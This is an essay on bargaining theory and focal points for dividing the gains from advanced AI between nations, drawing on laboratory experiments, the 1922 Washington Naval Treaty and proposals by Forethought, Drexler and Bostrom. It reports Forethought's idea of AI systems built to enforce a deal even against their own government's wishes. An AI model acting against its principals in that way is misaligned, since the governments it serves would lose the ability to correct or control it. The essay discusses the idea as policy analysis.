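4. Each side therefore prefers any share above 1 per cent of the 10,000 units to racing, and the acceptable range runs from 1 to 99 per cent.

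An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times the minimum it would accept instead of racing. Racing yields slightly more than 5,000 units on average, but the outcome is a coin toss that might ruin either side, and a party with logarithmic utility would give up nearly all of that average to avoid the risk.

The odds need not be even. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the race is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. An even split is worth 3.70 to each, so the United States accepts it as long as p is no more than 0.925, and China accepts it as long as p is at least 0.075. This is the source of Forethought's range of about 8 to 92 per cent. Its formulas also give the smallest share that each side would accept:

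| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Even split acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| 80% | 16% | 0.06% | Yes |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | Yes |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | No |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | No |

A country with a 90 per cent chance of taking everything would still accept a guaranteed 40 per cent share. Some deal is possible unless one country is certain to win, but if its victory is nearly certain, the deal has to heavily favour that country.

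Forethought also argues that the parties should expect to lose by waiting. At even odds, 9,800 units remain after each side has received its minimum. If news then raises either side's chance to 90 per cent, with each side equally likely to be favored, only about 6,016 units remain. The gain from a deal shrinks on average from any starting odds, because news that widens the gap between the sides' chances reduces the gain by more than news that narrows the gap increases it. The leading side may still hold out, since waiting improves its bargaining position, but the trailing side can offer it a larger share for settling early and still do better than by waiting.

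The acceptable range matters in tacit bargaining as well as in the treaty example. Even a conspicuous division cannot last as a focal point if it falls outside this range, because at least one party would rather race than accept it.

### A larger prize and a wider range

Forethought keeps the prize at 10,000 units. The rest of this calculation is the present author's own, and varies the prize to show the effect of growth itself. If the winner gets T units and the loser gets 1, at even odds, the race is worth √T units. A share s is therefore acceptable if sT is at least √T, which means s must be at least 1/√T. The acceptable range runs from 10 to 90 per cent for a prize of 100 units, and from 1 to 99 per cent for a prize of 10,000.

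The table uses a 90:10 split to show how the conflict changes over the same range. It compares the utility gained from the larger and smaller shares, measured first from the one unit a loser would have and then from the value of the race, which is the true no-deal outcome.

| Prize | Acceptable range | Larger share's utility ÷ smaller's, counted from losing | The same, counted from the race |
|---|---|---|---|
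| 100 | 10–90% | 1.95 | No limit (the smaller share adds nothing) |
| 10,000 | 1–99% | 1.32 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1–99.9% | 1.19 | 1.48 |

By either measure, conflict decreases as the prize grows. Once the prize reaches 10,000 units, the party with a tenth of it gets more than half as much benefit as the party with nine tenths. A larger prize also makes the party more likely to win more willing to split evenly. With 100 units, it accepts an even split only if its chance of winning is below about 85 per cent, but with a million units the limit rises to 95 per cent.

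But growth also adds to the divisions the parties could agree on, and it removes none. Equal shares, shares by population and shares by economic output can all be acceptable when the prize is only 100 units, and they remain so when it is a million. If the range of acceptable divisions were narrow, the parties could find one by working out what each would accept. When nearly every division is acceptable, doing this rules out almost none of them, so the parties need some other way to settle on one.

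The width of the range also depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose the winner of the race gets 9,000 units and the loser gets 1,000, perhaps because AI products and discoveries spread across borders. The race is then worth 3,000 units to each side, and the acceptable range narrows to between 30 and 70 per cent. These payoffs may be closer to what governments expect than Forethought's, in which the loser forfeits nine tenths of what it already has. Few official statements treat losing the AI race as a loss on that scale.

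### Small conflicts can still prevent agreement

Schelling made a conjecture similar to Drexler's. According to Isoni and colleagues, he thought rational players could "discipline" themselves to take the lesser share if coordinating was worth enough compared with what they gave up. The ten-cent game run by Crawford and colleagues poses a problem for both conjectures. A player who gave way in that game lost only 2 per cent of the better payoff, yet pairs matched less often than they would have by tossing coins. A party with logarithmic utility that settles for 50 per cent of a thousandfold expansion, when it could have had 90 per cent, gives up about 8 per cent of its gain in utility. The conflict in the laboratory was therefore smaller than the one that remains in Drexler's abundant future.

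Game theory suggests why softening a conflict is not enough to secure agreement. Suppose two parties must choose between a 90:10 split and a 10:90 split, with no cue to guide them. In one equilibrium, each party chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the two splits. By the present author's calculation, with utility measured relative to the race outcome, they choose the same split 45 per cent of the time when the prize is 10,000 units and 48 per cent when it is a million. However large the prize, the figure never passes 50 per cent unless something singles out one division.

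In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, larger stakes did not help players use such a cue when their interests conflicted. But the experiment scaled every payoff by the same factor, so the relative conflict never changed. One of the paper's referees proposed comparing payoffs of £5 and £6 with payoffs of £15 and £16, which would increase the common gain while keeping the disputed amount at £1. That would be a much better test of Drexler's idea, but the paper left it for future work.

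The disc games are more encouraging. If small sums of money are worth about their face value to students, the ratios in the table above can be compared with the ratios between the discs. A 90:10 split of 10,000 units has a ratio of 1.95. This falls between the game with discs worth 6 and 5, where nearness raised efficiency by 16 points, and the game with discs worth 8 and 3, where it raised efficiency by 6 points. This rough comparison can only suggest that great abundance might turn a hopeless conflict into one where a cue helps somewhat.

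Large stakes have a clearer effect once somebody has made an offer. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse small shares, but *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) found that they refused the same proportion less often as the sums grew, with the rejection rate approaching zero. So Drexler is probably right that parties will tolerate an unequal share of a huge gain. The experiment does not show that they could settle on the same unequal division without a proposal.

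### Power and rank

Some things that states want stay scarce however much output grows. If a government cares about being the strongest, or about its share of world output for its own sake, even a thousandfold expansion does not reduce the conflict, because one state can still gain rank or share only if another loses it.

On rank, Drexler replies that abundance can preserve people's relative positions while improving everyone's life. In an example from his 2018 talk, billionaires build starships and the world's poorest have orbital spacecraft. He conceded in the 2024 article that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". On security, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his views, grants that abundance addresses motivation but does not by itself make anyone safe. Drexler answers that a neighbor's wealth is dangerous only if the neighbor can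 use it to attack. He expects AI to make it possible to deploy defensive weapons on a mass scale and to inspect for threats without exposing other secrets.

Drexler's argument depends on those measures more than is first apparent from his payoffs. His *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) gives each of two great powers 95 points if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each faces an uncertain outcome between those extremes. Drexler writes that informed and mutually confident states would cooperate. Yet a state that is sure its rival will cooperate gains 5 points by seeking domination, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and cannot be a focal point.

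Even weak inspection would change that. If a rival who detects the attempt responds in kind, and the resulting contest is worth zero on average, seeking domination is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 5 per cent. Abundance makes the temptation small enough for a modest risk of discovery to outweigh it. Drexler adds in a footnote that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of regaining national territory. If domination were worth 200 points, the chance of detection would have to exceed 52 per cent to deter the attempt.

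### Parties that always want more

Forethought's result also depends on both sides being averse to risk. A party that values resources linearly, so that the last unit is worth as much as the first, values a race at even odds at 5,000.5 units. It will refuse anything less than half, however large the prize becomes. Two such parties have no deal that both prefer to racing, unless the race itself uses up resources. If only one party values resources this way, the deals that both would accept give it between 50 and 99 per cent, so its greater tolerance for risk works in its favor.

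Such parties may be uncommon among governments, but a movement or a company that wants to fill as much of space as possible with something it values could be one. Forethought answers that differences in attitude to risk can themselves make deals possible. In its example, a rich future and a poor one are equally likely, and two people will each receive 100 units in the rich future or 10 in the poor one. Annie values resources linearly and Bob logarithmically. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the future is rich, and she agrees to give him 8 if it is poor. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. For Bob, it is like going from a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5.

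Both gain by their own standards, but Annie ends up with 65 per cent of everything in the rich future. If parties made many bargains like this and AI gains turned out to be enormous, those who cared least about risk would own most of the gains.

### Deals that the winner could break

A division agreed when countries are equally likely to win the race has to hold even after one pulls ahead. By Forethought's formula, a country promised half of 10,000 units would rather race once its chance of winning passed 92.5 per cent, and a country certain to win would gain by taking everything. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would do little to deter a state that no longer needed other countries. The size of the gains would not deter a country certain to win either, because it would risk nothing by taking them all.

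Forethought considers several remedies:

- The two sides could grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. This works only if they can observe each other's strength, if no single violation is decisive and if both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed a similar logic by limiting defenses, which kept each side vulnerable to the other.
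- They could agree for a fixed period, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. But a side that expected to be stronger at the review would have a reason to race toward it.
- Each could hand some authority to AI systems built to carry out the deal, or to punish a breach, even against the wishes of its own government. The other side would have to be able to verify what those systems really do.
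- Together they could build a third force, run by AI systems, that was strong enough to enforce the terms on both.

Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture would work, though it admits that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange to trust. Nobody has tried the last two, and both require much closer technical cooperation than the United States and China have had.

Even a deal that held would leave two powerful rivals in place. A commenter on finm's forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), which summarizes the Forethought paper, worried that the rivals might fight, threaten each other or compete wastefully over space. The commenter preferred a single, jointly designed AI system, with each country having some influence over how it used the resources. That would remove the need to enforce a division of territory or wealth, but the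 countries would still have to divide the influence.

In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that anyone can yet tell what a wise deal would contain. He suggested that the parties settle only the general principles of exchange now and trust better-informed successors to apply them fairly. Agreeing on a principle might well be easier than agreeing on amounts that nobody can estimate. But the parties would still need to choose the same principle, and each could work out roughly which principle favored its own side.

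## Equal division

An equal split is the principle that comes to mind most readily. Of the countless ways to divide a sum among a given number of parties, only one is equal. An equal split also treats parties in the same position alike, and anyone can work it out without knowing who the parties are, what they own or how badly they want the money.

People often choose equal division even when they can see a reason for unequal shares. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta and coauthors in which two players each received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10 and other combinations were worth nothing, so unless one player held all four, the two had to divide the money through a demand game. When each held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held one ace and the other three, about half the players on each side still demanded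 £5. A third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, but just 12 per cent of those with three asked for £7.50.

### Why people split equally

An equal split is a focal point, but people may also choose it because they dislike inequality, are following a social norm, or have calculated that it serves their own interests.

John Nash supplied the calculation in 1953 by making one change to the demand game. In the ordinary version, the parties know exactly how much there is to divide. Nash supposed that they are slightly unsure, so that demands adding up to a little more than the expected total still have some chance of success. Suppose A demands 70 of 100 units and B demands 30, and that going one unit over the total cuts the chance of success to 98 per cent:

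1. If B asks for 31, it gets 31 with a probability of 98 per cent, or 30.4 on average. That beats a certain 30.
2. A can't profit from the same move, because 98 per cent of 71 is only 69.6.
3. If A expects B to ask for 31, A does better to ask for 69 and be sure of it than to insist on 70, which is now worth 68.6 on average.
4. B can keep pushing until the shares are about equal. At 50–50, 98 per cent of 51 is slightly less than 50, so neither side gains by asking for more.

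B can risk pushing for more because it has less to lose if the deal fails. In general, this reasoning leads to the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. When each unit is worth the same to both, that division is the equal split. For example, 50 times 50 is 2,500, while 70 times 30 is 2,100.

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, designed a game in which the calculation and equality give different answers. The players bargained over lottery tickets, each of which added one percentage point to their chance of winning $10. One role could earn up to 10 tickets in a round and the other only 5, and players switched between the roles. Four outcomes each had some claim to be the natural one:

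| Outcome | First role | Second role | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 | 16.8 |
| Gains in proportion to each role's maximum | 6.8 | 3.4 | 23.1 |
| Largest product | 8.4 | 2.9 | 24.4 |
| Largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 | 20.8 |

Each group of 12 players first played ten practice games against a computer, which trained them to begin at one of these outcomes. They then played 40 games against each other. Groups that began at equal gains or at the largest total moved away from those outcomes. By the end, the groups had settled on equilibria of the game, in a range that included the outcomes in the two middle rows.

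Binmore and colleagues then asked the players what was fair, and the median answer in each group was close to what that group had ended up doing. The players' sense of fairness seems to have come at least partly from the equilibrium their group reached. But this took dozens of rounds in which players were shown what everyone else had recently demanded, and parties dividing AI gains for the first time would have no such experience.

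In an ordinary division between two similar people, all four explanations predict the same 50–50 split. They are hard to tell apart in experiments because researchers can't remove the equality of a split, as they could a label, without changing what somebody earns. Changing the earnings also changes how much inequality there is to dislike, what the norm requires and what people would choose by calculation.

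One way around this problem is to change the payoffs as little as possible. In *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, Güth, Huck and Müller (2001) replaced an exactly equal option with one that slightly favored one side, and people made fair offers less often. Faillo and colleagues saw a much larger effect when one extra euro made their third option exactly equal. Both results suggest that exact equality itself attracts people. But *The Relevance of Relative Position in Ultimatum Games* reports an online attempt to replicate the 2001 result that gave no support to a focal-point explanation. The data fit better with the idea that people care about which player was ahead to begin with.

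### When one side has the advantage

The proposer and the responder in an ultimatum game are in different positions, but Isoni and colleagues report that an equal split is often the most common offer. They also report that offers often average between 40 and 50 per cent of the total and that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. If responders cared only about money, they would accept the smallest possible amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. A proposer who offers half could be generous or just afraid of rejection.

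In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) gave the responder the advantage. Players divided €12, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a stated amount. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer no worse off than without a deal, but responders asked for about half or slightly more.

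In another version, both players committed at the same time. The proposer in theory gains nothing by committing here. Proposers committed to half anyway, and responders' commitments clustered even more tightly around half than before. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain their results as a whole. Still, the clustering was tightest where the players had to guess each other's demands, as one would expect if they chose half partly because it was salient.

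Besides splitting the €12 in half, the players could have divided it so that each side gained the same amount. The proposer would have had €2 without a deal, so €7 for the proposer and €5 for the other player would have given each a gain of €5. The players seem to have mostly ignored this option. A country that expected to do well out of an AI race probably wouldn't ignore it, because it would want any division to start from what it could get by racing.

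### Equality needs a unit

Alvin Roth and several colleagues ran a series of experiments between 1979 and 1982 that showed that the division people agree on depends heavily on what they count. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) begins from a simpler study by Nydegger and Owen (1975). Ten pairs of students, talking face to face, divided a dollar, and every pair split it 50–50. Ten other pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one student and two cents to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the first student and 20 to the second, so that each earned 40 cents, rather than giving each student 30 chips.

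In Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment, pairs of anonymous players bargained over 100 lottery tickets by typing messages to each other. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize set for that player, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing. A player who can win only a fixed prize or nothing should value tickets in direct proportion to their number, whatever her attitude to risk. Nash's theory therefore predicts that the players will split the tickets equally, however large the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prize.

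In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When players knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received on average about 35 more tickets than the other. A 75–25 split, a difference of 50 tickets, would have given both the same expected money, so the average agreement was closer to equal money than to equal tickets.

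Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested in 1981 whether players were simply using whatever information they had to argue for more. They stated the prizes in chips that had a private cash value. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what they were worth, still split the tickets about equally. These players could have made the same arguments about chips that others had made about dollars, but they evidently didn't think chips were worth equalizing.

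When players had to divide the chips themselves, though, chips became the natural unit. Roth and Malouf had students bargain over chips worth one cent each to one player and three cents to the other. Students who knew only their own value divided the chips about equally. When students knew both values, the player whose chips were worth one cent got about 42 more chips on average, and 37 of the 41 agreements that divided all the chips fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money, inclusive.

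### Choosing the unit that pays

The last of these experiments shows people using equality to their own advantage. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) gave one player a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5. Dividing the lottery tickets equally gave each player 50, while equalizing expected money required giving 80 to the $5 player and 20 to the $20 player. They varied which players knew both prizes and whether each player knew what the other had been told.

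The outcome depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. Crawford (2013) recounts in *Behavioural Economics* that agreements clustered around 50–50 when that player did not know both prizes and moved more than halfway toward equal money when he did. Players could reveal their prizes, though the $20 players usually refused. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for 50–50 because it was the only equal division that both sides could calculate.

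Crawford points out that people who were only trying to be fair would not have hidden their prizes. The $20 players expected their partners to insist on equal money once they could calculate it, so they hid their prizes to keep equal tickets as the only candidate for an equal split. On this account, ideas of fairness work as focal points, and self-interested players try to control which one applies. Crawford summarizes the preferences in all three experiments as a ranking in which players equalized money if they could, then tickets, then chips.

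Having two kinds of equality to choose from could also prevent agreement. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of pairs in Roth and Murnighan's experiment that ended with nothing:

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other had been told | Players did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
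| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Pairs failed to agree most often when the $5 player knew about the inequality but could not be sure that the $20 player knew he knew. The $5 player then had good reason to ask for more than half, which the $20 player had little reason to expect.

Experience can settle whether people divide tickets or money equally. Roth and Schoumaker had players bargain over lottery tickets for prizes of $40 and $10, and let both see both prizes. For the first 15 games, each player unknowingly faced a computer program. Some players learned to expect about 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, which equalizes expected winnings. Others learned to expect 50 each. Players then spent ten games bargaining with people from their own group, whose recent records they could see. The groups kept their different expectations and earned different amounts, so either kind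 of equality can last once people have learned to expect it.

People who will argue for equal shares of a fixed total are much less willing to destroy part of it to make the shares equal. In another of Roth and Malouf's games, one player could receive at most 60 tickets and the other at most 30. The players could get equal shares only by leaving 30 tickets unused, and 17 of 19 pairs took 60 and 30 instead. A proposal to hold back one country's AI industry just so that others could keep up would probably meet the same resistance.

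### Expecting equality from strangers

People from different countries may not expect the same division. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, tested this online with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Two players each chose one of three outcomes and got nothing unless their choices matched. One outcome paid each player 30 cents. Each of the remaining two paid one player 50 cents and the other 20, which was ten cents more in total.

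Most people chose the equal outcome, but players in India chose unequal ones more often than Americans did. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a news report on the experiment, some did so even when it left them with only 20 cents. Jackson explained that a player who thinks the other is aiming for an unequal split will accept 20 cents rather than get nothing.

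Both groups predicted their compatriots' choices better than those of foreigners. Indian players wrongly expected Americans to choose unequal outcomes, and Americans expected Indians to play as Americans did. As a result, people coordinated more often and earned more with partners from their own country. The stakes were a few cents and the participants were not diplomats, but negotiators could make the same mistake if they assume that everybody finds an equal split obvious.

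### Half each, a share per state or a share per person

When two parties are similar, different definitions of equal division give nearly the same result. If France and the United Kingdom divided something equally by state, each would get 50 per cent. If they divided it equally per person, France would get about 49 per cent and the United Kingdom about 51.

Suppose instead that AI gains came to $10 trillion in some year and the whole world had a claim to them. Equal division could mean half for each of the two leading AI powers, an equal share for each of the 193 members of the United Nations, or an equal share for each person. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects about 8.3 billion people for 2026, including 1.41 billion in China and 349 million in the United States. Division by person would therefore give China about 17 per cent of the gains and the United States about 4.2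 per cent.

| Version of equality | United States | China | India | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each of two powers | $5 trillion | $5 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equal share per UN member | $52 billion | $52 billion | $52 billion | $52 billion |
| Equal share per person | $420 billion | $1.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $11 million |

Each version of equal division is simple and treats all the parties it counts alike, but the versions count different parties and so produce very different shares. Equal shares per state would give a citizen of Tuvalu about 150,000 times as much as a citizen of China. Equal shares per person would give everyone about $1,200, and the United States would get less than a tenth of what it would get if it and one other power split the gains equally.

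Any government can work out which version favors it. A country with fewer than about 43 million people does better with equal shares per state than with equal shares per person. Roughly four fifths of UN members are below that size, but roughly four fifths of the world's population lives in the larger countries. Governments would therefore probably vote for a different version than the world's people would.

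The United States and China both do best if they divide the gains only between themselves, so they share an interest in excluding other countries. They could still disagree about whether equality means equal shares per country or per person. A division by population would give China about 80 per cent and the United States 20. In Forethought's example of a race with one winner, both countries would prefer either a 50–50 split or this 80–20 split to racing, as long as the American chance of winning was between about 8 and 82 per cent. The 50–50 split still seems the more likely focal point, because governments usually deal with each other as states and because it requires no argument about why population should matter.

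Few people have proposed an exact equal division for the world. Forethought uses an even split between the United States and China to illustrate what both might accept. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed equal yearly payments from a fund of company shares and land taxes in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, but only for adult citizens of the United States. The UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote, is a model for equal shares per state, though governments have never treated those votes as claims to equal wealth. The proposal that the public own half of AI companies is an even split within a country.

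Most appeals to share the benefits of AI don't specify how much each country should get. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's charter, whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind's mission to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". Governments that disagree about every row of the table could endorse both phrases. Many of the other appeals the paper describes aim to speed up development in low- and middle-income countries. These appeals are based on need, and dividing the benefits that way would give poorer countries more per person than richer ones.

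Some proposals for equal division would divide something other than money. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources used to build AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the financial proceeds. Equal access has the same problem as equal lottery tickets with unequal prizes, because an account with an advanced AI system is worth more to someone with a computer and reliable internet than to someone without them. A country with good infrastructure therefore has reason to favor equal access, while a country without it has reason to ask for cash.

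By hiding their prizes, the $20 players protected the kind of equality that favored them. Governments can conceal some of what they expect to earn from AI, but their populations are public, and so is much of the difference in their infrastructure. This makes them more like the pairs in which both players knew both prizes. Those pairs' agreements were spread between two kinds of equality, and they failed to agree more often than pairs in which neither player knew both prizes.

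## Existing shares

Equal division ignores what the parties already have. Under an alternative rule, each party keeps its current percentage share as the total grows. If A holds 80 of 100 units and B holds 20, and the total grows to 1,000, A gets 800 and B gets 200. Companies pay dividends this way, and shareholders rarely argue about the split.

Dividing the gains in proportion to existing shares can be focal because the parties don't have to think of new numbers. It is also the only rule that leaves the ratios between their shares unchanged, which matters to governments that care about rank. People in Schelling's tax problem settled on it without discussion when they divided a bill in proportion to income.

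Even if the ratio stays constant, the gap can grow, in this example from 60 units to 600. B might reasonably prefer a rule under which both keep what they have and split only the increase equally. That would give A 530 and B 470, and if the total grew to 100,000, it would give A 50,030 and B 49,970. Under this rule, initial wealth has less effect on the final shares as the gains from AI grow, while under the proportional rule its effect stays the same.

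If nobody acts, AI gains go to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centers, to their customers, and to the governments that can tax them. This is the only kind of existing share that is also the default. Nothing makes it match each country's share of the world economy, so a government that wanted gains to follow GDP would have to negotiate for that like any other change.

### Claims that can no longer be met

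*Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2006) measured how much old shares matter to people who have to agree on new ones. Pairs of students in Vienna took a general knowledge quiz. In one version, the better performer earned a claim to 1,980 points and the other a claim to 510. In another, the claims were 1,640 and 850. Each pair then rolled two dice. If the dice came to 11 or 12, the experimenters paid both claims in full. Otherwise the budget shrank from 2,490 points to 2,050, and the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division or get nothing.

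By then the claims had no formal force, since either player could block any deal and both would lose everything if they didn't reach one. When the experimenters ran the same bargaining without a quiz or claims, every pair that reached a deal split the points equally.

Other students, with no money at stake, read about a similar problem and said what a neutral arbitrator should do. The table compares their answers with the real agreements and with four possible rules. Each figure is the better performer's share.

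| | Claims of 1,980 and 510 | Claims of 1,640 and 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Lower claim paid in full | 75.1% | 58.5% |
| In proportion to claims | 79.5% | 65.9% |
| Equal loss for both | 85.9% | 69.3% |
| Average fair division, according to outsiders | 75.4% | 65.2% |
| Average agreement between bargainers | 58.5% | 57.3% |

Outsiders favored proportion. When Gächter and Riedl described the four rules to another group and asked them to rank the rules, 19 of 29 students put proportion first when the claims were more unequal, and 27 of 31 did when they were less unequal. The equal split ranked last in both cases.

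People bargaining for themselves stayed much closer to equality. When the better performer had a claim to four fifths of the old budget, the average agreement was less than a third of the way from an equal split to a proportional one, and 9 of the 22 agreements were exactly equal. The better performer got hardly more than with a claim to two thirds.

Gächter and Riedl think the bargainers had two focal points. The claims made a proportional split stand out, and an equal split stood out because both players would get nothing if they failed to agree. The further apart these splits were, the more the agreements varied. In a related experiment published in 2005, they found that the claims and the players' differing views of what was fair influenced the bargaining from the opening offers onward.

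Existing shares should be less persuasive between countries dividing the gains from AI than they were in the experiment. The players had earned their claims minutes earlier in a test both had taken, while the history of a country's wealth is much more disputed. But a country with a strong AI industry could hold out for its existing share, which the quiz winners could not do because both players were equally badly off without a deal.

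It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from coordination. Isoni and colleagues count entitlements from earlier agreements among the precedents that can create focal points, but warn that such entitlements may also reflect what people think is right.

### The naval ratios of 1922

Great powers have used existing shares to stop an arms race. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. He also proposed fixing the capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 adopted.

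In a 1921 telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the American government said it had not picked Japan's naval ratio but had "taken the existing naval strength as it stands", with an allowance for work already done on unfinished ships. It described the alternatives as "competition in production or stopping where we are". Existing strength is a natural stopping point for much the same reason that a river is a good place for two armies to stop.

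Japan's planners had demanded 70 per cent of American strength rather than 60, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. A ratio of 10:7 would have made the American fleet 43 per cent larger than Japan's, while 10:6 made it 67 per cent larger. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure over the protests of his own naval officers, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). In return, the United States and Britain agreed to limit the fortification of their forward bases in the western Pacific. Hughes conceded this easily because he expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases anyway, according to The National Interest.

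The treaty is therefore imperfect evidence for focal points. The parties negotiated openly for about three months, and Japan got something valuable in return for accepting its existing share. Still, the treaty kept the ratio that Hughes had announced on the first day. 1914-1918-online calls this ratio an "anchor" for the negotiations, and the ratio had the same advantage as the first letter proposed in Schelling's puzzle.

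Even counting ships caused disputes. The Americans counted a half-built ship as half its eventual tonnage, and press reports from the conference put Japan's true strength closer to 50 per cent than 60. Japanese newspapers complained that Hughes had listed the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished when it was already in service. Japan eventually kept the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain got additional new ships to preserve the ratio.

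The ratio held for as long as Japan preferred it to a race to build warships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 gave Japan a higher proportion in some smaller types of ship, but many in its navy remained dissatisfied. In 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it demanded parity. When the United States and Britain refused, Japan walked out of another conference in London in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

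By then everyone had known the ratio for more than a decade, so it was probably more conspicuous than in 1922, but Japan no longer found it acceptable. Existing shares are particularly prone to this problem because keeping them means the lower-ranked party stays lower-ranked indefinitely. A country that expects to rise has the most reason to refuse, and it can appeal to equality between states as a rival principle, as Japan did.

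China could make the same argument about AI. It might accept a smaller share for a few years while it was behind, especially in return for something it wanted, such as access to chips. It would be much less likely to accept that share permanently.

### Letting gains follow shareholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed a version of the rule for companies. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, with their shares open to buyers around the world. Whoever owns 1 per cent of the shares gets 1 per cent of the distributed profits. Bostrom regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model, and he wants to prevent moves away from it, such as nationalization, at least as much as he wants to perfect it.

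In the most detailed example, a single American company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Private investors, charities and national investment funds buy them. Rival governments may buy them too, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The company can issue several classes of shares with equal rights to profit but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share, and it might reserve the classes with more votes for founders or for citizens of countries that accept certain rules on responsible AI.

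Foreign owners would need to believe that the United States won't take the company once it becomes enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests making public pledges, signing treaties and spreading data centers across several countries. A more unusual idea is to give countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centers stop working unless enough of those countries keep approving their operation.

Bostrom trusts property law more than a new international body. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, but the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to defend the arrangement. The model relies on a division that courts, traders and investors already expect one another to respect.

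The case for the fairness of open investment is weaker. Bostrom compares it with an American government project in which every US citizen has an equal stake and nobody else has any. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality, would be about 0.96 for the government project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, so open investment is more equal by this measure.

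But another common measure, the share held by the richest 1 per cent, gives the opposite result. This group owns almost half of the world's wealth, and share ownership is probably even more concentrated. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, held equal stakes, the best-off 1 per cent of the world would own only about 24 per cent of the project. Open investment includes more countries but gives more to the very rich. Bostrom points out, however, that governments would tax some of the profits and spend the money on people who own no shares, and that charities or public funds could buy shares on behalf of the poor.

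Opening a company to new investors may also spread the gains less than it appears to. The share price already includes the profits investors expect, so if they generally expect a company to become immensely profitable, its present owners collect most of that value when they sell, and buyers can expect only an ordinary return for their risk. Buyers earn more than that only if the company's gains from AI exceed what investors expected. This could well happen, but poorer countries would have to risk money they need for other things.

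### Objections to open investment

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objected that the model would reward the founders and first funders of AGI companies, who in Dai's view have made a catastrophe more likely. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's initial funding round for that reason. Bostrom replied that these people invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their returns afterward. Governments could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10 per cent on income or capital gains above $1 trillion, but a rate close to 100 per cent would be confiscation and so incompatible with the model.

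This reply leaves most of the division open. Taxes of 20 per cent and 70 per cent both fall well short of confiscation but would give the public very different shares. Respect for existing ownership can settle who gets the after-tax profits, but the parties need another focal point for the tax rate.

Other critics doubt that the promises would hold. A summary of the debate on LessWrong, an online forum, notes that China restricts foreign investment and has considerable control over its companies, and that even the United States may be unable to commit credibly. Bostrom answers that this affects whether anyone will adopt the model, which is a separate question from whether they should, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the United States to pay. Bonds are a limited comparison, though, because a government that defaults on them loses access to cheap borrowing,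 while a government that seized the world's most valuable company might no longer need to borrow.

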